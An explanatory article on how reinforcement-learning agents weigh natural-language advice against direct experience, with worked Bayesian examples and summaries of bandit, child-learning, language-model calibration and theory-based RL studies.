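# How learning agents combine language instructions with direct experience

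## What language and experience each give a learning agent

A learning agent is a program that observes an environment, chooses actions and changes its behaviour based on what follows. It can learn about an unfamiliar environment by acting and seeing what happens, or from what others have said or written. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, give the example of a novice who wants to forage for mushrooms. Alone, the novice needs many outings to learn which slopes and soils are promising, and tasting the wrong mushroom can be fatal. An experienced forager can shorten this process with two sentences. A warning about the red ones with white spots lets the novice learn of a danger without another person being poisoned, and a tip to look near oaks after warm rain narrows the search.

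Neither sentence makes a forager. The novice still has to recognise an oak, and the expert may be wrong.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In a simple example game, the agent is a blue square in one corner of a board nine squares wide and eight high. A green square sits in the opposite corner, 15 moves away, and some of the squares between are yellow or purple. Reaching green gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Touching yellow ends the attempt with no reward, and touching purple has no effect. At the start, the agent has only the colours and no information about what they do.

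At each step the agent receives the state (what is where on the board), picks an action (up, down, left or right), and gets back a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The rule that picks the action is the policy, usually a neural network. The aim, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, is a policy with the highest expected return, where the return adds up future rewards and counts later ones for less:

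G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward on the square where the agent stands at step t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 that is 15 steps ahead is worth 0.99^15 = 0.86 now. If the agent makes a detour and needs 17 steps, the reward is worth 0.84. Discounting therefore favours short routes, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

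An agent can get better at this game without ever working out how the board behaves. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, uses the term model-free for methods of this sort. Many of them keep a running estimate V(s) of the return to expect from each state s, and after every move from s to a next state s′ they adjust it:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The step size η is small, and the bracket is the gap between the old estimate and the one implied by the last move. (In practice the estimate often covers a state and an action together, so the agent can pick the action with the highest estimate.) Learning is slow because each update uses only one move. The first time the agent reaches the green square, only estimates near it change. The next success extends the change one square further back. In this simplest version, the estimate for the starting corner doesn't change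 until the agent has walked the same route to green about 15 times. The agent also has to find green by luck the first time, because no other square gives a reward.

The alternative is to learn a world model, the agent's own representation of how the environment responds to actions, and to plan with it. Murphy presents this as a remedy for methods that need too much interaction. On the grid board, an agent whose model represents squares by colour can die on one yellow square and predict what every other yellow square will do. An agent that keeps a table of values for individual squares would update only the entry for the square where it died. The drawback of planning with a model is that errors in the model lead to errors in the plans.

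Information from a sentence is also easier to add to a world model than to a policy network. "Yellow kills you" describes how the environment behaves, and part of a world model represents that behavior. In a policy network, it is hard to identify any weight that represents yellow being deadly.

### Measuring speed, transfer and harm

Sample efficiency is how little interaction an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers usually count the steps, attempts or lives it takes to reach a threshold. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, write that RL methods need millions or billions of interactions. Language can reduce that number. Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, gave agents suggestions from a language model (LM), a neural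 network trained on text that can read and write it. In BabyAI, a family of small grid worlds, these agents reached their thresholds at best nine times faster, with larger gains in harder environments. These counts leave out computing time. Colas and colleagues' agent needs only a handful of lives to learn a simple video game, but one run takes between an hour and a day on a data-centre graphics processor.

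A threshold throws away most of what happened on the way. A learning curve keeps it, with performance on the vertical axis and the amount of interaction on the horizontal one. To get a single number back out of the curve, Colas and colleagues use the normalised area under it, nAUC, which runs from 0 to 1. For a game with several levels and a budget of N attempts, one can write it as

nAUC = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N

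where p_n is the share of levels that the agent has solved by the end of attempt n. Suppose there are four levels and ten attempts. An agent that solves one level on each of its first four attempts scores 0.85. An agent that solves nothing for six attempts and then all four levels in a row scores 0.25, although it too has finished the game. Now take one that solves two levels on its first two attempts and then gets stuck for good. It scores 0.475, well above the late finisher. With a budget of 20 attempts the order flips: the late finisher has 0.625 and the stuck agent about 0.49. So an nAUC means little without its budget, and values from studies with different budgets do not compare.

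Generalisation is performance in environments, rules or texts that the agent did not meet in training. Experimenters measure it by scoring the agent on environments they have held back. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that classical RL trained and tested on the same environment. On the grid board, a mild test would shuffle the yellow and purple squares, so that the new boards come from the same distribution as the old ones. A harsher test would change the distribution, for instance with boards on which purple kills and yellow does not. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) still treats the harsher kind as a fundamental challenge for RL, and argues that a few training environments cannot be enough without prior information about the structure of the problem. A sentence such as "on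 this board purple kills you" is prior information of that sort, and without it an agent that has only ever died on yellow would have to learn about purple by dying on it.

Safe exploration means trying out actions while limiting harm during learning. It is measured by the number of violations (deaths, collisions, broken limits) over all of training. A good final score does not show this number, since the agent may have died many times before reaching it. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* argued that performance during learning matters because evaluation often happens at the same time as learning.

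Exploration itself does harm. Under the common ε-greedy rule, an agent takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, an agent on a square next to a yellow one will step onto it 2.5 per cent of the time, however well it has learned that yellow is deadly. Reward does not guarantee caution either. In the grid game, an agent that dies loses only the reward it would have collected. An agent that maximises its return should therefore prefer a risky 15-step route to a safe 17-step one as long as the chance of dying is below 1 − 0.99², or about 2 per cent. This is a reason to assign a numerical cost to each broken limit, separate from the reward.

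### What each source leaves out

Text is easy to share, so one forager's sentence can help every novice who reads it. In slides on their work, Colas and colleagues describe advice as a way of spreading the burden of exploration across people. Text is also general. The warning "yellow kills you" covers every yellow square on a board, including the ones nobody has touched.

Language is imprecise and can be wrong. For example, "Be careful near the edge" does not specify which edge or what happens there. In the ten video games that Colas and colleagues studied, players wrote advice for later players. Only 64 per cent of the messages contained anything about how to win, and 11 per cent contained an error. Some skills are also very hard to put into words, and people gained little from advice in games that required quick reactions.

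Experience has roughly the opposite faults. The agent has almost no information more reliable than what it tried and what happened, although an outcome may be partly chance, and the agent may not see enough to tell one situation from another. Murphy gives the example of seeing a door, which could be in many places. The larger problem is that every observation takes a step and some lose the agent a life, and a hundred steps on purple give no information about orange.

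Language and experience can each make up for the other, but not equally well. If an adviser wrongly calls yellow objects safe, the agent loses a life the first time it touches one and discovers the error. But an agent that obeys a false warning about purple objects never touches them, so it never gets evidence against the advice. In one game studied by Colas and colleagues, a human player and the researchers' model both received a false warning about harmless green blocks. Neither touched green in the first three episodes, while other players touched it about five times in the same period. Two learners in one game cannot show how common the problem is, but the mechanism does not depend on the game. An agent therefore has reason to treat advice as evidence rather than fact, for instance by Bayesian updating, which weighs each possible set of rules by how well it accounts for both what happened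 and the advice.

### Linking words to things

None of this works without grounding, which means linking words to the objects, actions and events they refer to. For example, the agent has to connect the word "yellow" with yellow squares. For a network with no prior training, "yellow" is an arbitrary code, and the network has to learn what it refers to from many pairs of text and experience.

In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) put an agent in a simulated room with two objects and gave it a one-word instruction from a list of 59 words for shapes, colours, patterns and the like. The agent received a reward of 1 for choosing the right object and −1 for the wrong one. It learned nothing from reward alone, even after millions of episodes. It learned once the researchers added prediction tasks, such as predicting the next image from the current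 image and the action, and predicting the words of the instruction from what was in view. Even then, it went through thousands of episodes before it showed any sign of word learning.

Much of the early training must have gone into learning to see and move rather than learning language, because an agent that already knew two other words learned 20 new ones notably faster than an agent that started from scratch. Once trained, the agent could also apply words to new cases. It followed colour-and-shape phrases that were kept out of training, and it applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly. It made mistakes when applying "lighter" and "darker" to new colours, but did better than chance.

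Older language-trained RL agents learn what messages mean from thousands of episodes paired with language. Colas and colleagues left these agents out of their comparison, where an agent gets only one message about a new game. They argue that an older agent given a single unfamiliar message would behave exactly like one without language. That seems plausible, but they did not test it. Their own agent relies on a pretrained LM, which can already turn "yellow kills you" into a rule about deadly contact. The agent also receives the board as a list of objects with their colours, so unlike a robot with a camera, it never has to learn what yellow looks like.

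### Where a sentence can enter the agent

In 2019 Luketina and colleagues divided the field by whether language is part of the task itself. In what they call language-conditional RL, it is. For example, if a board has a green, a red and a white square, and the reward depends on an instruction such as "go to the red one", an agent cannot tell what counts as success without the text. In language-assisted RL, the task is complete without text, and the text only helps. Examples include a note that yellow is deadly and, in their own illustration from a platform game, notes on which doors a key opens and how the skulls move. The categories overlap, since step-by-step directions can speed up learning in a task that an agent could solve without them.

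The survey by Luketina and colleagues is now out of date as a description of the field. They found more work on language-conditional tasks than on language-assisted ones. Most of the work used artificial sentences generated from templates, and only a handful of papers used free descriptive text. They called for more use of pretrained language models, which Jain and Grossmann build on, as do Colas and colleagues.

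The division is also rather coarse for someone building an agent. Luketina and colleagues give examples of a goal (go to a certain door), a constraint (avoid the scorpion) and a fact (scorpions are fast), and an agent needs to treat each differently. It also needs to treat instructions, which tell it what to do, differently from descriptions of how the environment works.

The builder has some choice as well. "Yellow kills you" can raise the probability of a rule in the agent's world model, or it can become a charge for every contact with yellow. With the first, the agent can still find out that the sentence was false. With the second it mostly cannot, which is right for a cliff edge and wrong for a rumour. A suggestion could be binding, but Jain and Grossmann add it to what the agent observes, so that the agent learns when to follow it and when to ignore it. Common places of entry, with examples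 from the grid game, are these:

| Content of the text | Example | Where it can enter the agent | What experience can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | "Yellow kills you" | Beliefs: rules that fit the sentence become more probable | What happens on contact with yellow |
| A goal | "Get to the green square" | Reward: a score for doing what the text asks | Whether a high score goes with real success |
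| A suggestion | "Try the top row first" | Choice of action: a push towards some moves, or an extra input | Returns with and without following it |
| A description | "Walls block you, purple squares do nothing" | Policy input or world model | Whether the next states match the predictions |
| A comment on an attempt | "You turned too early and hit yellow" | Training signal: a correction to the policy | Whether later attempts go better |
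| A prohibition | "Never touch orange" | Cost: a charge for each violation, separate from reward | How often the agent breaks it, though obedience gives no evidence on whether the ban was needed |

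## Weighing advice against experience

To treat advice as evidence, an agent needs a rule for how much a sentence should change its beliefs. It can use Bayes' rule, which applies to a sentence in the same way as to a death on the board. For each observation, the agent divides the probability of that observation if yellow is lethal by its probability if yellow is harmless, then multiplies its odds that yellow is lethal by the result.

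### Advice as one more observation

Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.25 that yellow objects are lethal, which is odds of 1 to 3. Someone who knows the game then says "avoid yellow". The agent's builder has assumed that such a speaker says this with probability 0.8 if yellow is lethal (people forget to mention things) and with probability 0.1 if it is harmless (people also get things wrong). The sentence is therefore eight times as probable if yellow kills:

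odds after the advice = (1/3) × (0.8 / 0.1) = 8/3, a belief of 0.73

Next the agent touches a yellow object and survives. In this example a lethal object fails to kill 5 per cent of the time, and a harmless one never kills:

odds after surviving = (8/3) × (0.05 / 1) = 0.13, a belief of 0.12

Surviving the touch counts for more than the warning because it favours "harmless" by 20 to 1, while the warning favours "lethal" by only 8 to 1. The order makes no difference, so an agent that touches yellow first and hears the warning afterwards also ends at 0.12.

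A warning from a reliable speaker still leaves a 27 per cent chance that yellow is harmless. The speaker wrongly warns about only one harmless colour in ten, but the agent expects three harmless colours for every lethal one, so false warnings make up more than a tenth of the warnings it hears.

So far the speaker has always known the game. Now suppose the speaker knows it only half the time, and otherwise says "avoid yellow" with probability 0.1 whatever the truth. The probability of the sentence is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 if yellow is lethal, and still 0.1 if it is harmless. The ratio drops from 8 to 4.5, and the advice raises the belief that yellow is lethal only to 0.60. If the speaker is informed with probability r, the ratio is 1 + 7r, so advice from a speaker who is never informed (r = 0) leaves the belief unchanged.

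| Belief that yellow is lethal | Speaker always informed | Speaker informed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After "avoid yellow" | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| After then touching yellow and surviving | 0.12 | 0.07 |

If being informed is a lasting trait of the speaker, the agent can learn about the speaker as well as about yellow. Its belief that the speaker is informed starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.73 when it hears the warning, because in this example an uninformed speaker seldom warns about anything. The belief then rises to 0.89 if the agent touches yellow and dies, or falls to 0.53 if it survives. The same speaker's next warning, about purple, would multiply the odds that purple is dangerous by 7.2 in the first case and by 4.7 in the second. One false alarm does little harm to the speaker's credibility, since even informed speakers sometimes give one.

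With several speakers, the calculation depends on whether their warnings are independent. If two fully informed speakers independently warn about yellow, the two ratios multiply to 64 and the belief reaches 0.96. If the second speaker only repeats the first, the second warning adds no evidence, so the belief should stay at 0.73. An agent that reads advice from many people will become far too sure if it counts every copy as new evidence.

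### When a warning is worth testing

Suppose that a harmless yellow would bring the agent a gain G, perhaps a shorter route, and that dying costs it C. With belief p that yellow is lethal, touching it is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × G > 0.95 × p × C

where 0.95 is the chance that a lethal object really kills. At a belief of 0.73, the gain must exceed about 2.5 times the cost of death. At 0.60 it must exceed about 1.4 times the cost, and at the original 0.25 about a third of it.

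Suppose that, on the board from the example game, the 15-step route to green crosses a yellow square and the safe route takes 17 steps. The short route adds only 0.017 to the return of each attempt, while a death loses the 0.84 that the safe route would have earned. If later attempts count as much as the present one, testing the yellow square is worthwhile only if the agent has about 125 attempts left. After a warning from the half-informed speaker, it needs about 70, and with no warning, about 16.

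An agent with 100 attempts left should therefore obey the fully informed speaker every time. If the warning is false, the agent will never find out, as with the harmless green blocks in Colas and colleagues' game. On its last attempt, it will still give the warning a 0.73 probability of being true. Its reasoning is sound, because an attempt that never touches yellow is equally probable whether or not yellow kills. The agent's builder might wrongly conclude from a log with no deaths on yellow that the warning worked, when a false warning would produce the same log.

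An agent can learn about yellow without touching it, either by seeing another agent touch it and survive or by catching the speaker in an error about something else. Such an error is weak evidence here. Suppose the half-informed speaker has warned about both yellow and purple, so the agent's belief that each is dangerous is 0.67. If the agent then touches purple and survives, its belief about yellow drops only to 0.61. Sharing results between agents helps more, because one death then informs all of them. Ten agents that pool their results reach a total of 125 attempts after about 13 each.

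### The instructed bandit task

People face the same problem when someone gives them a tip about a choice they can also try out. Su, Ho and Gureckis (2025), in *Integration of Language and Experience via the Instructed Bandit Task*, studied this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard test of learning named after slot machines. The player repeatedly picks one of several arms. Each arm gives a random number of points around its own fixed mean, which the player does not know. Players who check a hint risk losing only some points.

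Their Bayesian model comes from Ho and Gureckis (2023), in *Learning from language and experience*. It turns each hint into a function f of the arm means μ, which gives 0 where a set of means fits the hint perfectly and a negative number where it does not:

| Hint | Value of f for a given set of means |
|---|---|
| "Arm 1 is more than 25" | 0 if arm 1's mean is above 25, otherwise −∞ |
| "Arm 3 is the best" | 0 if arm 3 has the highest mean, otherwise −∞ |
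| "Arm 1 is around 40" | Minus the distance between arm 1's mean and 40 |
| "Two arms are similar" | Minus the smallest distance between any two means |

The belief about the means, given the history of rewards h and the hint l, is then

P(μ | h, l) ∝ P₀(μ) × P(h | μ) × exp(γ f_l(μ))

The three factors are the prior, experience and the hint. Su and colleagues added γ, which sets how much the hint counts. If the hint is "arm 1 is around 40", consider a set of means in which arm 1 is at 50. At γ = 0 the hint has no effect. At γ = 0.1 that set keeps 37 per cent of its weight, and at γ = 1 it keeps less than 0.01 per cent.

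To combine a hint with the rewards it has seen, the agent first updates its beliefs on the rewards alone. It draws many sets of arm means from those beliefs, weights each set by how well it fits the hint, and picks one set at random according to the weights. Then it plays the best arm in that set. This last step, Thompson sampling, makes the agent explore in proportion to its uncertainty.

The experiment had 63 participants, two of whom were excluded from the analysis because they had not finished. Each played 15 games with five arms and 20 choices per game. In the scenario that Su and colleagues describe most fully, the arms had means of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 70. Some games had a helpful hint, such as which arm was best or how wide the range of the arms was. Others had a misleading hint or none. The hint stayed on the screen throughout.

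Helpful hints raised the share of choices that went to the best arm, and misleading ones lowered it. The same was true of the Bayesian agent and of Centaur, an LM that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from past psychology experiments to imitate human behaviour. Hints that gave only partial information also helped, by saving some exploration.

People who learned from the hint which arm was best usually tried it first, but then spent 5 to 7 choices exploring the others. The Bayesian agent stayed on the best arm almost throughout. Su and colleagues take people's exploration as a sign that they use experience to validate what they hear. That is probably part of the reason, but the same people also played games with misleading hints, so by the later games they had good reason to check. Checking also lost them few points. Trying each of the other four arms once gives up 150 points on average,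 out of the 1,400 that the best arm would bring over 20 choices.

The model can't recover from a wrong hint if it codes hints as strictly true or false. If someone says "arm 1 is the best" and it isn't, every set of means that fits reality gets a weight of exp(−∞), which is zero, and no amount of data can raise it. Lowering γ doesn't help, since any positive number times −∞ is still −∞. After a thousand payouts near 20 from arm 1 and a thousand near 70 from arm 5, the exact posterior would still rank arm 1 as the best. The sampling method fails differently, because once the rewards are clear enough, none of the sampled sets fits the hint. All the weights are then zero, and the pseudo-code that Ho and Gureckis published has no step for that case.

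A finite penalty solves this. If f is −1 instead of −∞ when the hint is false, the hint favours "true" by a ratio of e^γ. Setting γ = 2.08 gives the ratio of 8 from the yellow example, and γ = 1.50 gives the ratio of 4.5 for the half-informed speaker. So γ can represent how much the agent trusts the speaker, but only if the penalty is finite, which allows for the speaker being wrong.

The experiment could easily have missed this problem. The misleading hint in the main scenario was that the arm paying 20 was better than the arm paying 60, but the best arm paid 70. Su and colleagues infer from the rising curves that every learner discovered the hint was false, but a learner could keep believing it and still settle on the arm that paid 70. By the formula, an ideal learner's first choice would be the best of the five arms with probability 0.2, exactly as with no hint, because the order of two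 arms carries no information about whether a third beats them both. But Su and colleagues report that choices under this hint started below the no-hint baseline. People who simply try the praised arm first would produce such a dip. A false hint about which arm is best would have been a harder test.

Su and colleagues also compared the models' sequences of choices with the human ones. They averaged the choices at each step, correlated the two patterns, and subtracted the correlation from 1, so that 0 means identical patterns.

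| Hint | Centaur's distance from people | Bayesian agent's distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | 0.677 |
| Helpful | 0.060 | 0.677 |
| Misleading | 0.112 | 0.801 |

Centaur matched people's choices far better than the Bayesian agent did, without being fitted to this task. Su and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian account of how language and experience combine may be missing something. The first row gives reason to doubt this, because the Bayesian agent was just as far from people when there was no hint to combine with experience. Most of the gap must therefore come from how the agent explores. The Bayesian agent also ran on default settings, whereas Centaur was trained to imitate people, including their habit of trying other arms. The result shows that Centaur predicts average human choices well in this task, but not that it weighs advice correctly, since people themselves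 may not.

### How people treat instruction

In some older experiments, the false advice did concern the choice at hand. Doll, Hutchison and Frank (2011), in *Dopaminergic Genes Predict Individual Differences in Susceptibility to Confirmation Bias*, found that people relied too heavily on instructions at the expense of learning the actual rewards. Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this with 126 people, 103 of whom performed well enough to be included in the analysis. Participants saw pairs of unfamiliar symbols, chose one symbol from each pair and learned whether they had won. One symbol in each pair won more often. Before starting, participants read that a particular symbol had the best chance of being correct, although it was the worse of its pair.

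Each pair of symbols appeared 80 times. Using a statistical model, Tardiff and colleagues estimated that the typical participant picked the better symbol about 43 per cent of the time in the pair with the false instruction, compared with about 66 per cent in an equally difficult pair without any instruction. Participants slowly moved away from the advice, but in a final test without feedback, they still preferred the falsely praised symbol almost 5 to 1 over another symbol that had won exactly as often.

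Doll and colleagues explain this as a learning bias in which, after the advice, wins on the recommended symbol count for more and losses count for less. Suppose the symbol wins 40 per cent of the time, and the learner triples the effect of each win and cuts the effect of each loss to a third. Its estimate of the win rate will settle around 86 per cent, and more practice will not correct it. A Bayesian learner, by contrast, uses the advice only to set its initial belief, so the advice matters less as outcomes accumulate.

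Tardiff and colleagues compared several such models and found that a different one fitted their participants better. In this model, people learn the praised symbol's value correctly but add a fixed bonus to it when they choose. If the praised symbol is worth 0.4 and the other 0.6, a bonus of 0.3 is enough to keep them choosing the worse one. Distorted learning would produce similar mistakes, but an agent's builder can correct a bonus immediately by deleting it, whereas an agent that has learned distorted values has to practise again.

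In Brown University's (2011) account of the 2011 experiment, Michael Frank, one of the researchers, argues that a tendency to believe instructions is usually efficient, because advice is often right and, with a sign like "Danger: high voltage", experience is a terrible way to learn. The threshold for testing yellow leads to the same conclusion. It makes sense to obey even a fairly doubtful warning when testing it could be fatal, but people who obey for 80 rounds of a game with symbols, where a test risks only a point, have waited too long.

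People adjust to an adviser's record when they can see it, but only partly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which participants received advice from LMs and then learned the right answers. They relied more on helpful advisers than on unhelpful ones, and did the same with short fixed hints. But reliance on a consistently unhelpful model fell to roughly chance only among people who had already been very confident in their own answer.

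Instruction can also curb exploration even when it is entirely true. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of coloured pipes with four hidden functions: a squeaker, a light, a musical pad and a mirror. An adult told some children she would show them how her toy worked, then demonstrated the squeaker. With a second group, the adult broke off right after the demonstration because she had forgotten something. With a third, the adult set off the squeaker as if by accident. The fourth group saw no demonstration.

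| What the child saw | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A full demonstration by a knowledgeable adult | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| The same demonstration, then an interruption | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| An adult who found the squeaker by accident | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 6.2 | 1.15 |

Bonawitz and colleagues explain the first row with a Bayesian model of a helpful teacher, who shows whatever will best lead the child to the truth. If the toy also had a light, such a teacher would have shown it. Suppose that before the lesson a child gives even odds that the toy does more than squeak, and that a good teacher would leave out the other functions only one time in ten. After a lesson on the squeaker alone, the child's belief in further functions should drop to about 0.09. If the adult found the squeaker by accident, the omission is not evidence against other functions,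 so the belief stays at 0.5.

So the children seem to have judged the source before drawing conclusions from it. In a second experiment, with 64 children, they did so even with a lesson for someone else. Children who overheard an adult teaching another child explored little, much like those who had the lesson themselves. Children who overheard the same lesson given to a grown-up explored more, perhaps because a grown-up might need to be told different things. (They may also have found the other child more interesting to watch, as Bonawitz and colleagues admit.)

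Likewise, in the grid game, if an expert warns about yellow but doesn't mention purple, that is some evidence that purple is safe, provided the expert knows about purple and had room to mention it. An agent that draws this conclusion when the expert was hurried or never reached the purple squares will walk into them even if they are harmful.

### Whether language models rely on advice to the right degree

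Many newer agents use an LM to interpret advice, and sometimes to weigh it too. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested how three small reasoning models weigh advice on multiple-choice questions. They added a line to some prompts saying that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a particular option was correct. They then sampled hundreds of responses to each prompt to measure how much the probability of that option changed.

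The response was close to Bayesian in form. Across most of the range, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about the same factor on average, whatever the model had believed before. But the factor was the wrong size. With four options, a hint from an adviser who is right with probability q and otherwise picks a wrong option at random should multiply the odds by 3q/(1 − q). This factor is 1 if the adviser is right 25 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing, and 0 if the adviser is never right, which should reduce the odds to zero. Yet the two models that took this test moved substantially towards the suggested answer in both cases. Explicit warnings not to trust a source weakened the effect but did not remove it.

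The models moved away from an option after a hint that "the answer is not (X)", so they could use negative information when someone stated it outright, but they failed to infer it from a number about the source. Guo and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards models for following suggestions. They showed that a small artificial network learns to follow a useless source if it is rewarded equally for following that source and a useful one. They had no access to the real models' training, so this explanation remains a guess for those models. Larger models may also behave better.

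An LM can rely on words even when nobody has offered advice. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) examines bandits whose arms have meaningful names, and finds that the names bias the LM's exploration even though they are unrelated to the rewards. The names act as hints, which help if their associations happen to fit the task.

Agents can also fail to benefit from good information. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), ten LM agents played a 25-armed bandit for 100 rounds and could see what their peers had tried. Simple programs without an LM could use this information to do better, but the LM agents did not. The arms they copied were good. With GPT-OSS, the copied arm was better than any the agent had found on its own in 93 per cent of comparable cases. Yet GPT-OSS agents with peers earned only about half as much reward per token (the unit of text a model processes) as those working alone. That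 measure also falls when an agent uses more text, so it may overstate the loss.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) is the most direct test of reliance. Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check it or take it over. Every scenario states its probabilities and costs, so they could calculate the best action at each step. The strongest of seven models, GPT-5.6 Sol, made all three decisions correctly in 97 per cent of the scenarios. The other six did so in between 56 and 82 per cent.

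Many of the errors involved checks on the partner. In 32 scenarios the best choice was to skip the check, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for one in 29 of them. Across models, more than half of the unneeded checks would have been useless even if free, because no result could have changed what to do next.

In another 15 scenarios, the model could learn about its partner through the work itself by accepting a slightly higher cost at the start. One of these offered routes from two advisers. Reserving both routes cost 1.837 in the first round, while relying on one adviser cost 1.860 but revealed whether that adviser was any good. Over all three rounds, relying on one adviser was cheaper, at 8.68 against 9.28. Sonnet took the informative option in only one of the 15 scenarios and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none, while Sol took it every time. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Sonnet always paid for information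 when it was called an audit, but never took the option of learning through the work.

Chu and Huang tried to fix this by doing the Bayesian arithmetic for the models, giving them the exact probabilities about the partner in 24 scenarios. Haiku corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six but made three new ones. So a builder who calculates that yellow is lethal with probability 0.60 and passes the number to an LM cannot assume that the LM will act on it sensibly. A safer design also computes the choice outside the LM, with a rule like the threshold for touching yellow, and uses the LM only to estimate how probable the sentence would be if yellow were lethal and if it were not.

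## Inferring the rules of a new game from advice and play

Colas and colleagues' agent divides the work in roughly this way. An LM estimates how probable a message would be under different rules, while ordinary code updates the agent's beliefs and picks its moves. The yellow example had only one uncertain rule, but in a new game this agent has to learn how each object moves, what happens when two objects touch, and how to win.

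### Rules written as small programs

The design comes from theory-based RL, which Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, proposed as an account of how people pick up a video game in minutes. A theory-based learner doesn't estimate a value for every state. It looks for the rules behind what it sees, and it writes each guess as a short program in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), a small language for Atari-style games made of coloured squares. One such program, which they call a theory, contains:

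- a type for each colour of object, such as a missile, a chaser, a random mover or a block that never moves
- an effect for each pair of colours that can collide (one kills the other, pushes it, transforms it, or nothing happens)
- rewards for some of these collisions
- conditions for winning and losing, such as "win when no green is left"

A theory is a program, so the agent can run it as a simulated game. The agent copies the current board into the simulation, tries a move and sees the result without risking a life in the real game.

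Tsividis and colleagues tested their agent, EMPA, on 90 games that 300 people also played. They scored each player on how many levels it finished and how few steps it took. EMPA came within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 of the games. A double deep Q-network, a standard model-free learner, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of them. The Q-network has no built-in concept of objects or goals, so much of this gap comes from EMPA's built-in knowledge. EMPA's planned exploration also mattered. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced it with the ε-greedy rule, the agent failed badly in games that require several steps in the right order, because random moves rarely fetch a key and then reach the door.

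EMPA could learn only by playing. Tsividis and colleagues suggested extending it to learn from language, and Colas and colleagues built such an extension.

### Scoring a theory against play and advice

The agent scores each theory T against its experience E and the message L:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

The prior, P(T), favours theories with few rules. Any two colours interact with probability 0.25, and the nine kinds of interaction in Colas and colleagues' version of VGDL are then equally likely. So before any evidence, "yellow kills the player" has a probability of about 0.03, and "nothing happens" has 0.75. Each object's death also has a 0.1 chance of counting towards a win or a loss.

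To estimate P(E | T), the agent breaks its experience into small events: an object moved, appeared or vanished, a reward arrived, or the level ended. It then simulates each moment under the theory. Suppose the player's square steps onto yellow and vanishes. The agent sets the simulated game to the state just before the move, repeats the move in 20 separate simulations, and counts how often the player vanishes. The player vanishes in all 20 if yellow kills in that theory, and in none if it doesn't. An object that wanders at random might take the observed step in 5 of the 20 simulations, which gives that event a probability of 0.25. The agent multiplies the probabilities of all the events, so a single count of zero would rule out a theory permanently unless the code sets a minimum probability above zero.

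To compute P(L | T), the agent gives the LM a plain-English description of the theory and asks it to write advice for a future player. The agent then multiplies the probabilities that the LM assigns to each successive token of the real message, so the LM doesn't have to generate any text. The product is tiny for any message of normal length, but only its relative size across theories matters.

Suppose the message is "yellow kills you", and the LM gives it 200 times as much probability when the description includes that rule as when yellow is harmless. The prior odds of "kills" against "nothing happens" are 1 to 27, so the message raises them to 200 to 27, or about 7 to 1. Between these two rules, the agent now gives "kills" a probability of 0.88.

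Colas and colleagues acknowledge that the LM is not an accurate model of how people write. They argue that this is acceptable because the inference uses only relative likelihoods. The absolute scale therefore doesn't matter, but the ratios still have to be about the right size. With a ratio of 8 instead of 200, the agent would end with a probability of 0.23. The formula has no parameter like Su and colleagues' γ to adjust how much weight the advice gets.

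The agent also assumes that the adviser knows the game. In slides on the work, Colas and colleagues explain that a full treatment would have to infer what the adviser had experienced, what the adviser concluded from it, and how the adviser put that into words. They instead assume that the adviser's beliefs match the true rules, so they only need to model the wording. The agent has no separate belief about whether the adviser is reliable, but it can still recover from a false message because the LM assigns some probability to almost any text.

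The LM is also instructed to mention every important interaction, including everything that kills, so a message that doesn't mention purple should count somewhat against theories in which purple kills. Bonawitz and colleagues' preschoolers similarly inferred from a full lesson that what it left out wasn't there. This inference is risky with human players' messages, because the players had no such instructions and often left things out.

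### Searching with twenty candidates

Even with five kinds of objects, there are far too many theories to score. Colas and colleagues put the number above 10^20 in their main text and at 10^30 in an appendix. The agent keeps 20 candidates and improves them with a particle filter, a method that represents beliefs by a population of guesses. One round has two parts:

1. The agent resamples the population in proportion to the posterior, so that good theories get copied and bad ones disappear.
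2. It makes five attempts to change each candidate, one rule at a time. It always keeps a change that raises the posterior. If a change halves the posterior, it keeps it half the time, which helps the search get out of dead ends.

The agent does one round every 20 frames, or one second of play. When it dies or meets a new kind of object, it does 20 rounds in a row. Colas and colleagues also tried ten candidates, but the search sometimes failed to find a good theory in time for the agent to survive.

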